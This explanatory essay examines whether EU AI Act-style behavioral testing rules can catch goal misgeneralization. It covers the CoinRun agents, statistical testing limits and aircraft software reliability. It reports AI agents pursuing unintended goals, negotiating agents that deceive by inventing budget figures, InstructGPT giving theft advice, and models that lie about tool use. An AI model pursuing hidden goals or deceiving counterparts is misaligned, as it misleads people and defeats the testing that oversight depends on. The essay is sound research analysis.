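# Whether behavioral robustness requirements are enough to regulate misgeneralized goals

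## What goal misgeneralization is and what behavioral robustness rules require

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, even though training rewarded the intended one. This is a problem for regulation because such a system can behave correctly in all the situations where someone checks it.

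Goal misgeneralization requires a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. These shifts are often mundane. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine that changes how a model's input images look. After such a shift, a model may get worse at its intended task. In goal misgeneralization, the model remains capable but pursues the wrong goal.

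### The CoinRun experiment

The concept's standard example comes from the video game CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which also ends the episode.

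The researchers trained the agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and ran the agents again without further training. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin on the way. This happened across several training runs with different random seeds.

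The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same place, so pursuing either goal produced the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Even an agent that cannot see the coin will sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often that would happen and used it as a baseline. Their agents missed the coin less often than the baseline predicts, so the coin influenced them slightly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found an even smaller effect. Over 1,000 episodes, the average reward was nearly identical whether the coin was visible or not.

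Both teams also reduced the problem by varying the coin's position in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. These are small changes to training, but they depend on knowing that the coin's position needs to vary. The original training set already had 100,000 different layouts, which didn't help the agents learn the goal because the coin's position wasn't among the things that varied.

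Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in their other experiments. An agent that learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Its training had not established whether the goal was defined by color or shape. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

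Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten example dialogues in which the computer requests the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model responded "What's 6?" It had learned something like "ask at least one question, then answer".

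### The definition

Shah and colleagues supplied the term "goal misgeneralization" and the more general of the two formal definitions. They start from the fact that training selects a model by its score on the training data, and two models can earn the same high score there but act differently elsewhere. Which model training produces depends on chance and on inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others.

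A model is *capable* of a task in a setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, gets it to do the task well there. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* in a setting if an observer can view what it does there, without tuning, as achieving that goal well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, but its behavior there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

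In symbols, let f be the model, G the intended goal and Y′ the test setting. Write Cap(f, Y′) for everything the model is capable of there and Goals(f, Y′) for every goal its untuned behavior is consistent with. The definition requires that

G ∈ Cap(f, Y′), G ∉ Goals(f, Y′), and G′ ∈ Goals(f, Y′) for some G′ ≠ G.

In the training setting Y, by contrast, G and G′ both belong to Goals(f, Y). For CoinRun, G is getting the coin and G′ is reaching the right-hand end. The capability condition needs a little more argument than it seems to. An agent that can cross a whole level can presumably stop at a coin halfway along, and the success of agents trained with randomly placed coins in 2 percent of levels also suggests this. But those agents had the mixed levels from the start of training, which is not quite the quick tuning that the definition requires. Shah and colleagues call their own account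 of capability provisional.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning. They compare two explanations for the path τ that a system follows. Either an agent optimizing some reward produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the test setting is low and, on average, the path is more probable given an agent than given a device, or p(τ | agent) > p(τ | device).

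Langosco and colleagues checked this on a 20-by-20 grid, small enough for exact calculation. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a system that had memorized one route and moved at random when started elsewhere. It was also 0.9999 for a system that went to the correct goal, so identifying a wrong goal also requires checking for low reward. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. This limits its use as a regulator's test.

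### Capability failure, and why skill can make things worse

A capability failure is the simpler case, in which a system fails in a new situation because it cannot do the task. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. The agent has to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order it does not know. It trained alongside an expert bot that visits them correctly, so it learned to follow the bot. The capability failure occurred when the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map.

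They then replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the bot skilfully through the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly, even though it observed each penalty and could in principle have changed course. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, far more than the agent received.

An incompetent system causes accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, as Langosco and colleagues put it. Less obviously, growing skill can also create the distribution shift. Shah and colleagues placed an agent in a small world where it earned reward for chopping trees, and where trees grew back more slowly the fewer were left. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. While it was bad at chopping, it had to improve whether its goal was to chop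 as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. Its reward peaked, and then it stripped most of its environments bare and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to spare the last trees. An inspector who looked only at performance up to the peak would have seen steady improvement.

The line between the two failures is less clear outside such toy worlds. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, discusses a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler. The classifier could be described as good at detecting rulers or bad at detecting cancer. Hadshar argues that a badly wrong goal often lowers visible performance, and that a developer is unlikely to deploy a system that visibly does not work. This is a fair point about crude cases, but it offers little reassurance about a system whose wrong goal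 produces the intended behavior in nearly every case its developers examine.

### Whether the examples show a learned goal

Both definitions concern behavior. Shah and colleagues say that a model need not represent a goal internally or have any desire to pursue it. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had aims. Langosco and colleagues also use "goal" for goal-directed behavior, and they concede that other objectives might explain what they saw. For example, the CoinRun agent may have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall.

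They tested that rival explanation by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favors "move right" over "move to the wall". But the agent also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and is used to train the component that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The two components therefore fitted different wrong goals, so anyone describing the agent's goal has to say which component they mean.

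Hadshar concludes that the examples conclusively show only "behavioral or functional" misgeneralization, because researchers could observe what these systems did but not what they had learned. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the Shah paper, made a similar point about one such system in an interview that Hadshar quotes: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." As of 2023, Hadshar had found no case of goal misgeneralization outside demonstrations and no real-world harm from it.

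Hadshar mentions a possible reply: the distinction may not matter, because a capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever goes on inside it. That is surely right for someone injured by the system, but only partly right for a regulator, who also has to predict what the system will do in untested situations. "It wants to reach the right-hand end" and "it moves right when the screen looks like this" lead to the same predictions on CoinRun levels, but could lead to different ones in a game where the agent has to go left for a while to reach the right-hand end.

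It may also be unclear what ordinary commercial training rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative without exception, because nearly all its training questions were innocuous. But the people who rated its answers were instructed to put helpfulness first, so they may well have rewarded answers like this one. In that case the model correctly learned a flawed reward, which is a different problem called specification gaming. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

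### Two kinds of rule

A *behavioral robustness requirement* is a rule that a system meets or breaks by what it observably does over a range of conditions, whatever produces the behavior inside it. A regulator might write:

> The provider shall show that the system completes its declared task, with no action from the prohibited list, in at least 99.9 percent of trials under each operating condition in the annex.

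A *motive-level requirement* is a rule that a system meets or breaks by what it is aiming at, and what anyone has seen it do does not settle the matter. For example:

> The provider shall not release a system that pursues a goal other than its declared task, whether or not that goal has yet affected what the system does.

Suppose the declared task is collecting coins. A skilled CoinRun agent passes the first rule if the annex lists only levels with the coin at the far right, but fails if the annex includes levels with the coin in random places. The regulator doesn't have to explain the failure, and the rule treats the agent the same as one that falls into a pit. Advocates of behavior-only regulation count this as a strength. Under the second rule, the agent is in breach as soon as training ends, even if no one has tested it with the coin moved, provided that its goal really is "move right".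 Because the breach depends on what the agent's goal is, the dispute about learned goals becomes a legal dispute.

Some rules fall between the two. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, for instance, refers to propensities, a model's tendencies to act in certain ways when it is able to.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is a real example of a rule of the first kind. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that decide on university admissions or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, especially those caused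 by its interaction with people or other systems.

The robustness duty in Article 15 does not refer to the goal a system pursues. Nolte and colleagues read it as protection against unintentional causes of poor performance, which is close to what machine-learning researchers mean by maintaining performance on noisy or shifted data. The Act defines performance as a system's ability "to achieve its intended purpose", and the provider sets that purpose. A misgeneralized goal would therefore breach Article 15 only by reducing performance. It is unclear how large a reduction would count as a breach, since the Act does not define "consistent" performance, and Nolte and colleagues want technical standards to say how to measure it. Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on the original data with accuracy on altered data. That test would detect a failure like the CoinRun agent's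 only if the altered data included levels where the coin had been moved.

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. Its duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. High-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products already covered by EU product-safety law have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The core requirements have not changed, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

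### The question

By definition, goal misgeneralization produces bad behavior in at least one situation. A behavioral rule that covered every situation a system will ever meet would therefore catch it without anyone having to examine the system's goals. Actual rules are based on a sample of situations, so they can miss it.

A competent system may pass every test in a behavioral rule while its conduct in those tests fits both the intended goal G and some other goal G′. Can a regulator keep the harm from G′ acceptable through requirements on observable performance alone, by choosing the test conditions, the pass marks and the monitoring after release? Or must the rule also require evidence about which goal the system has?

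The answer may depend on how often G and G′ call for different actions, how much damage the first divergence does, and whether the tests include the *trigger conditions*, the features of a situation that make the two goals diverge. Requiring evidence about goals is worthwhile only if someone can produce evidence good enough to enforce the requirement.

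## The argument that regulators need only observable performance

The case for regulating behavior alone is short, and much of it is right. It has five numbered premises, although the two that begin with "so" are really conclusions from the others:

1. Regulation exists to prevent harm, and AI systems cause harm through what they do.
2. A goal that never changes a system's behavior does no harm.
3. So every misgeneralized goal that matters must eventually appear as a behavioral failure.
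4. Regulators can forbid such failures and test for them.
5. So regulators need not say anything about goals.

The best support for premise 1 comes from legal scholars, and for premise 4 from people who certify machine-learning systems. Premise 3 is the problem, because its "eventually" can mean several things.

### The legal case for ignoring motives

Regulators often set a result and leave the method to the firm. Executive Order 12866, in the text published by the US health department (HHS), tells US federal agencies to "specify performance objectives" where feasible instead of the manner of compliance. This approach suits AI because developers keep changing their methods, and a rule about results can outlast those changes.

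*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin, gives the fullest legal defense of premise 1. They start by noting that liability for defamation, some copyright damages and most crimes depends on what the defendant intended. They argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so a company might escape liability by giving a task to a program instead of an employee.

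Ayres and Balkin's solution is to use objective standards, which courts already apply to people in two ways. A court can ascribe an intention, treating someone who acts knowing that injury is substantially certain as having intended it. Or it can compare the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, whatever the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use those programs to a duty of reasonable care.

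They also explain why courts consider a defendant's state of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its falsity. Some false and damaging statements go unpunished as a result, but a stricter rule would deter honest people from speaking. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be intimidated. This strongly supports premise 1. Much of the intuition that motives matter comes from cases about blaming people, and a regulator who keeps a product off the market isn't blaming the product.

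In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay disagree with Ayres and Balkin and think it often makes sense to treat AI conduct as intentional. They argue that courts use legal intent to decide who is bound by a contract, who deserves punishment and who should pay, and that it was never a description of anyone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man claimed he had been joking when he agreed in writing to sell his farm. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds.

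For AI, Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh five factors: how much initiative the system takes, how persistently it pursues an objective, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it is used. A court could find intent for a negligence or product claim but not for a criminal charge. Responsibility would always fall on people and companies, not on the machine.

Gervais and Nay support the persistence factor with an experiment. They asked an AI agent to build a working web server with user authentication, then sabotaged it with missing software, file-permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up. It changed its methods instead, sometimes starting again in another programming language. They point out that courts infer purpose from this kind of persistence in people.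 They also disclose that Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran the experiment with little human steering, and did the preliminary evaluation.

The result supports premise 3 less than it might seem to. The CoinRun agent is persistent too, since it gets past one obstacle after another on its way to the right-hand wall. Persistence is evidence that a system has some goal, but it can't show which of two goals the system has if both call for the same actions.

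Courts also have an advantage over regulators because a judge infers intent from a known act that has already happened, whereas a regulator deciding whether to approve a system has to predict its future acts. The legal scholarship shows that society can assign responsibility for a machine's actions without proving what the machine was aiming at, but it doesn't show that a machine's past actions are enough to predict its future ones.

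### Goals that make no difference

Premise 2 is close to a truism. Suppose two systems, one with the intended goal and one without it, act identically in every situation they will ever meet. Nobody is worse off for having the second system. Under Shah and colleagues' behavioral definition, it is hard even to say how the two systems' goals would differ.

Gervais and Nay offer a useful comparison with animals. Animals pursue goals and adapt to their surroundings, but courts have not responded by asking what a dog intended. They hold the owner strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, if the dog has a known dangerous propensity. (The comparison isn't perfect, as Gervais and Nay acknowledge, because nobody engineers a dog's aims.)

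*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contains an apparent objection. It distinguishes between behavioral properties, which an observer can define from a system's inputs and outputs, and "cognitive" properties, which depend on how the system reaches its decisions. Its main example is an AI that passes the ordinary driving test. We let people drive after a short test because we assume they understand traffic rules, notice what other drivers intend and can use their judgment in situations the test didn't cover. We can't justifiably assume this of the AI, so passing the test is weaker evidence of its ability to drive.

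This is a good point, and it casts doubt on premise 4, in particular on how much anyone can learn from a test. It isn't an objection to premise 2. The missing understanding matters because the car may do something dangerous on a road that wasn't part of the test, and that would be a difference in behavior.

Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "never". It is true of a goal that makes no difference in any situation the system will meet, but not of one that has merely made no difference so far.

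### How a regulator could test for failures

It is often easy to forbid bad behavior without mentioning motives. In a second experiment, Gervais and Nay had two AI agents negotiate software licenses in 100 simulated sessions. The agents misled each other without being asked to, for example by inventing budget ceilings. A regulator could prohibit false statements about budgets without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive.

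Testing is harder, and the most developed proposal for it is statistical. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticized the draft EU AI Act for demanding a huge volume of documents without setting a testable level of quality. They compare their three-part approach to the randomized trials that test whether a drug works. Doms works for TÜV Austria, which inspects and certifies products.

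The developer first has to define the application domain precisely enough for someone to draw random samples from it. No formula could capture every case a realistic system might meet, so Nessler and colleagues ask for a written procedure for gathering one random case at a time. For a medical system, the procedure would specify the X-ray machine and how staff position the patient. They give the example of a kitchen knife, for which one can sensibly ask how likely it is to fail to cut a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private European household. The same knife would probably have a different failure rate in a commercial kitchen.

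The next part is a set of minimum performance requirements, which the developer derives from a risk analysis. The developer chooses a target likelihood for each harmful error and the model has to meet it, whereas in ordinary engineering the likelihood of a fault is usually given.

Finally, testers draw independent random samples from the domain and count the failures. No information about the samples may reach the training process or the engineers. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed certification test sets, because so much money would depend on a fixed set that it would end up being used in training. They also oppose rules about the content of training data, arguing that only tests of the finished model can show what it learned.

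In symbols, let D be the defined application domain and ε the largest acceptable failure rate. The requirement is that

P(the system fails on x) ≤ ε, for an input x drawn at random from D.

Goals don't appear in this formula, but it offers more protection against goal misgeneralization than one might expect. A misgeneralized goal causes trouble when use differs from training, and these samples come from the domain of use, not from the training data. If a CoinRun agent will encounter coins in all parts of a level, a correct definition of D includes levels with coins in different places, and a random sample will soon contain one. The tester can therefore find the failure without suspecting that the agent has learned to run right, provided that whoever defines D knows that coins won't always be at the right-hand end.

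Nessler and colleagues describe mismatches between a system's training data and the data it receives in use as an unsolved problem for certification. Their certification method is primarily for "locked" systems, which stop changing before the test. They think testers can measure how chat assistants respond to typical first prompts, but that tests with random prompts don't predict what a user can extract by deliberately searching for a bad answer.

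An earlier TÜV Austria white paper from the same circle, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), was narrower still. A reviewer noted that its audit catalog was limited to low-criticality applications and to problem areas such as supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. The catalog is not public, according to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), so outside auditors can't use it directly.

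Nessler and colleagues incorrectly confine the "alignment problem", the difficulty of ensuring that a system's goals lead to the behavior people want, to systems that keep optimizing themselves after release. The CoinRun agent was locked and had finished learning when it ran past the coin. It failed because of what it had learned in training.

### Three readings of "eventually"

Premise 3 holds that every misgeneralized goal that matters must eventually appear as a behavioral failure. This could mean any of the following:

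- **On some possible input.** There is at least one situation in which the system would behave wrongly.
- **In the test.** At least one such situation is among those the testers try.
- **In time.** The wrong behavior appears early enough, and recognizably enough, for someone to correct it before it does unacceptable harm.

Premises 1 and 2 establish the possible-input reading, because a goal that does harm must do so by changing behavior in some situation. They also establish that the system actually encounters that situation. But they leave open whether anybody sees a failure before the harm, since the harm itself may be the first visible failure.

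Premise 4 requires more than the existence of the failure somewhere. The failure must also appear in the test if a regulator relies on testing before release, or appear in time if the regulator relies on correction after release, and its existence guarantees neither.

CoinRun shows how much the readings differ. The agent's wrong goal affects its behavior on some possible inputs, but it shows up in the test only if someone thinks to move the coin. Testing the agent on thousands of new levels with the coin still at the right-hand end would accurately measure its performance on such levels but would not reveal the wrong goal.

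Catching the failure in time depends on people recognizing it as well as seeing it. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a proposed remedy for the problem, repeated the original agent's training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper plausibly attributes the 3.63-percentage-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent therefore got the coin in most test levels while showing little sign of pursuing it. Watching it play provided clearer evidence. In one level, it jumped up and down forever, ignoring a coin just to its left.

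An agent trained with the proposed remedy went back for the coin in the same situation, but its overall score was only 65.42 percent. The difference between the two agents is obvious on screen, yet their scores are about six points apart.

An agent that scores 59 percent would fail a pass mark of 99.9 percent, whatever the cause. But the score is less helpful where the task is so hard that a realistic pass mark is 55 percent, and the developer can't tell from it what to fix. A developer who attributed the score to a lack of skill might train the agent on more levels of the original kind, which would make it better at running to the right.

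### The standard and the evidence for it

A rule sets a standard that a system has to meet, and it needs evidence that the system meets it. Behavior can be the standard or the evidence, and the argument for behavior-only rules switches between the two.

The rule "the system shall not perform a harmful act on any input" refers only to behavior and covers every harmful act, so adding a clause about goals would prohibit nothing more that matters. However, testing can verify compliance only if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all.

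*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* explains why the limits of testing are a bigger problem for neural networks than for ordinary software. Testing can reveal defects in either, but it can't prove that there are none. Engineers can sometimes prove this mathematically for ordinary software. They can also measure coverage, for example by checking that their tests have run each line of code and each logical branch. Neural networks have no comparable parts for measuring coverage.

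Engineers often test the hardest cases, assuming that a system that can handle those can handle easier ones. The paper cites simulations in which this assumption failed for AI drivers. An agent may get through a complex intersection and then fail in a simpler scenario. The paper also rejects the number of simulated miles as a measure of safety unless someone can show which roads, weather and traffic those miles covered.

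This pessimism needs a small qualification, because Nessler and colleagues mention methods for formally verifying some neural networks when an engineer can specify exactly what the network should do. But "perform no harmful act" is far from an exact specification, especially for a system that talks to people.

The statistical proposal avoids the problem by adopting a weaker standard. With enough samples, a test can support the claim that a system fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. But this standard does not cover every failure, because a system can meet it and still do something terrible on that fraction of inputs or on an input outside D. The argument for behavior-only rules therefore uses "behavioral failure" in two senses. Premise 3 is true of failures on any input, while premise 4 is true of failures common enough in a well-defined domain for a test to find them.

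Regulators have faced this gap between standard and test before. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), makers of heavy diesel truck engines in the 1990s had to meet an emissions limit in a laboratory test, which averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to favor responsiveness over emissions control. Coglianese and Nash recount in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the US Environmental Protection Agency sued in 1998 and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million. They see an "eerily similar" pattern in the later Volkswagen scandal, which led to a $14.7 billion judgment.

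The diesel cases differ importantly from goal misgeneralization because the engine makers knew what the test was and built engines to pass it, while nobody designed the CoinRun agent to fool a tester. But the regulator's position is similar. The diesel standard was about pollution, but the evidence came from a limited set of laboratory conditions, so an engine could pass the test and still breach the standard.

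The argument establishes only part of premise 5. It shows that regulators need not mention goals in the *standard*, but not that they can ignore goals in the *evidence*. A regulator could keep a purely behavioral standard and still ask what goals a system has, because the answer could give reason to expect good or bad behavior in untested situations. Similarly, building inspectors ultimately care only whether a building stays up, but they ask for structural calculations because they can't wait to observe it in every kind of storm.

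*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* holds that behavior isn't enough, but it also describes the validation of cognitive properties as "extremely difficult, if not impossible" at present. If both claims are right, behavioral tests may be inadequate and still be the best evidence available. It would therefore be premature to conclude that regulators should demand evidence about goals.

### Liability, monitoring and updated tests

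Defenders of behavior-only rules can argue that tests before release don't have to catch everything, because regulation continues after release and failures will appear in time for someone to correct them. They can support this argument in three ways.

Holding developers liable for the harm their systems cause would give them a reason to look for dangerous situations that no regulator has thought of. They also know more about their systems than the regulator does. Ayres and Balkin would treat a harmful AI program much like a defectively designed product. For language models that defame people, they propose duties to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly, warn users and keep updating the system as problems emerge.

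How well this works depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, a developer is liable for failing to take reasonable care, which depends largely on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Before anyone published the CoinRun result, a developer could have argued convincingly that training on many different levels was careful enough. Negligence therefore has the same weakness as testing, since both depend on somebody thinking to move the coin. Strict liability avoids this by making the developer pay whether or not anyone could have foreseen the failure.

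Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance, pooled compensation funds or enterprise liability for opaque systems in wide use, where proving a specific act of negligence may be unrealistic. Enterprise liability places the cost of an activity's harms on the business that runs it. They would also allow courts to draw adverse inferences against a company that controls a system but can't explain its behavior. That would give companies a financial reason to find out what goals their systems pursue, even without a rule about goals.

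But the duties Ayres and Balkin propose cover how a company designs and trains a system, as well as what the system does. If a reliable way of finding unintended goals existed, a court might well decide that a reasonable company would use it. Their work supports the claim that nobody should have to prove a machine's intentions, but not the stronger claim that regulators should look only at outputs.

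Another reply is continuous monitoring. Any test before release relies on a guess about the conditions of use, whereas monitoring records the real ones. This would work well for CoinRun, because once the coins had moved, the developer would soon see from the logs that the agent was standing at the right-hand wall without a coin, and could retrain it. A missed coin is easy to detect and does almost no harm, so the developer can learn from many of them. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard where bad outputs are hard to tell from good ones, or where the first failure does irreversible damage.

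Retraining can also make a model worse at meeting its original requirements. Nessler and colleagues warn that any change to a model carries this risk, and that only a new statistically valid test can show whether the model has improved or got worse. Where updates are frequent and automatic, they say, developers can't test each version as rigorously as the first. A company that corrects its model every week therefore knows less about each new version than it did about the first.

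The remaining reply is to update the tests. When someone discovers a new trigger condition, regulators can add it to the definition of the application domain and require every later system to handle it. The CoinRun results suggest that correcting the problem can take little effort, since a small change to the training levels greatly reduced it. The difficulty is identifying each condition. Either someone imagines it in advance, as the CoinRun researchers did, or a deployed system encounters it first. In the second case, whether behavior-only regulation has worked depends on how much harm that first failure caused.

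## Failures too rare to show up in testing

Nessler and colleagues propose random-sample testing, but the number of test cases limits how low a failure rate this method can establish. A system in mass use could pass even a very large test and still fail many times.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a tester draws n cases at random from real use. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so if the cases are independent, all of them pass with probability

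(1 − p)ⁿ.

To rule out a failure rate of p at 95 percent confidence, the tester needs enough cases that a system with that rate would pass all of them at most 5 percent of the time. This means (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The tester therefore needs

n ≈ 3/p

tests without a single failure. If one test fails and the rule tolerates it, the same level of confidence takes about 4.7/p tests.

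A failure that happens once in 10 million uses has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million tests, so a system with this fault will usually get a perfect score. Ruling the fault out would take 30 million tests. But people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). At a billion uses a day, the system would fail about 100 times a day.

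| Tests without a failure | Failure rate ruled out at 95 percent confidence | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 |

A regulator probably cares more about the number of failures than about the rate. If people will use a system N times, then n tests without a failure support the claim that the expected number of failures is at most 3N/n. If a bank's credit-scoring system handles 30,000 applications a year and passes 300,000 tests without a failure, the bank can claim at most 0.3 expected failures a year. For a chatbot used a billion times a day, the same test result would only support a limit of 10,000 expected failures a day. Behavioral testing is therefore much more informative for systems that handle fewer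 cases, which include many of the high-risk systems under Article 15.

### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, because safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement wasn't excessive, because at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

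The same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test for this level of reliability. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing the first failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

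Butler and Finelli also checked whether developers could shorten testing by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing is enough.

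Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t hours without a failure. On their analysis, the probability that the system runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. So testers would have to observe a billion hours without failure before they could expect even odds of a billion more.

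Someone who starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable needs less testing, but then most of their confidence comes from that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours has to believe roughly that before testing starts. They insist that such a belief needs a scientific basis. Evidence about which goal an AI system has learned could in principle provide part of that basis.

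Neither paper found a way to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by testing. Butler and Finelli thought the options were to relax the requirement or give up on measuring compliance by experiment, and they liked neither. Littlewood and Strigini suggested arranging the software's surroundings so that people rely on it less. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognizing that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

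In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier argument, with some changes. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program judging the results was correct. They also denied having set a single numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Both points apply to language models, which are easy to test in bulk but whose answers are often hard to judge.

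### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The strongest behavioral method at present tries to make the test cases as realistic as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about the use of tools or helping with violent crime. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade its real traffic the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

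They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Their sample comes close to the random sampling from actual use that Nessler and colleagues want, although it left out business customers, coding tools and conversations with attached files.

The main test concerned GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. They made these final forecasts after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day.

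The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the same 13 (54 percent). The cases come from three releases and include only disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16, a much less striking difference.

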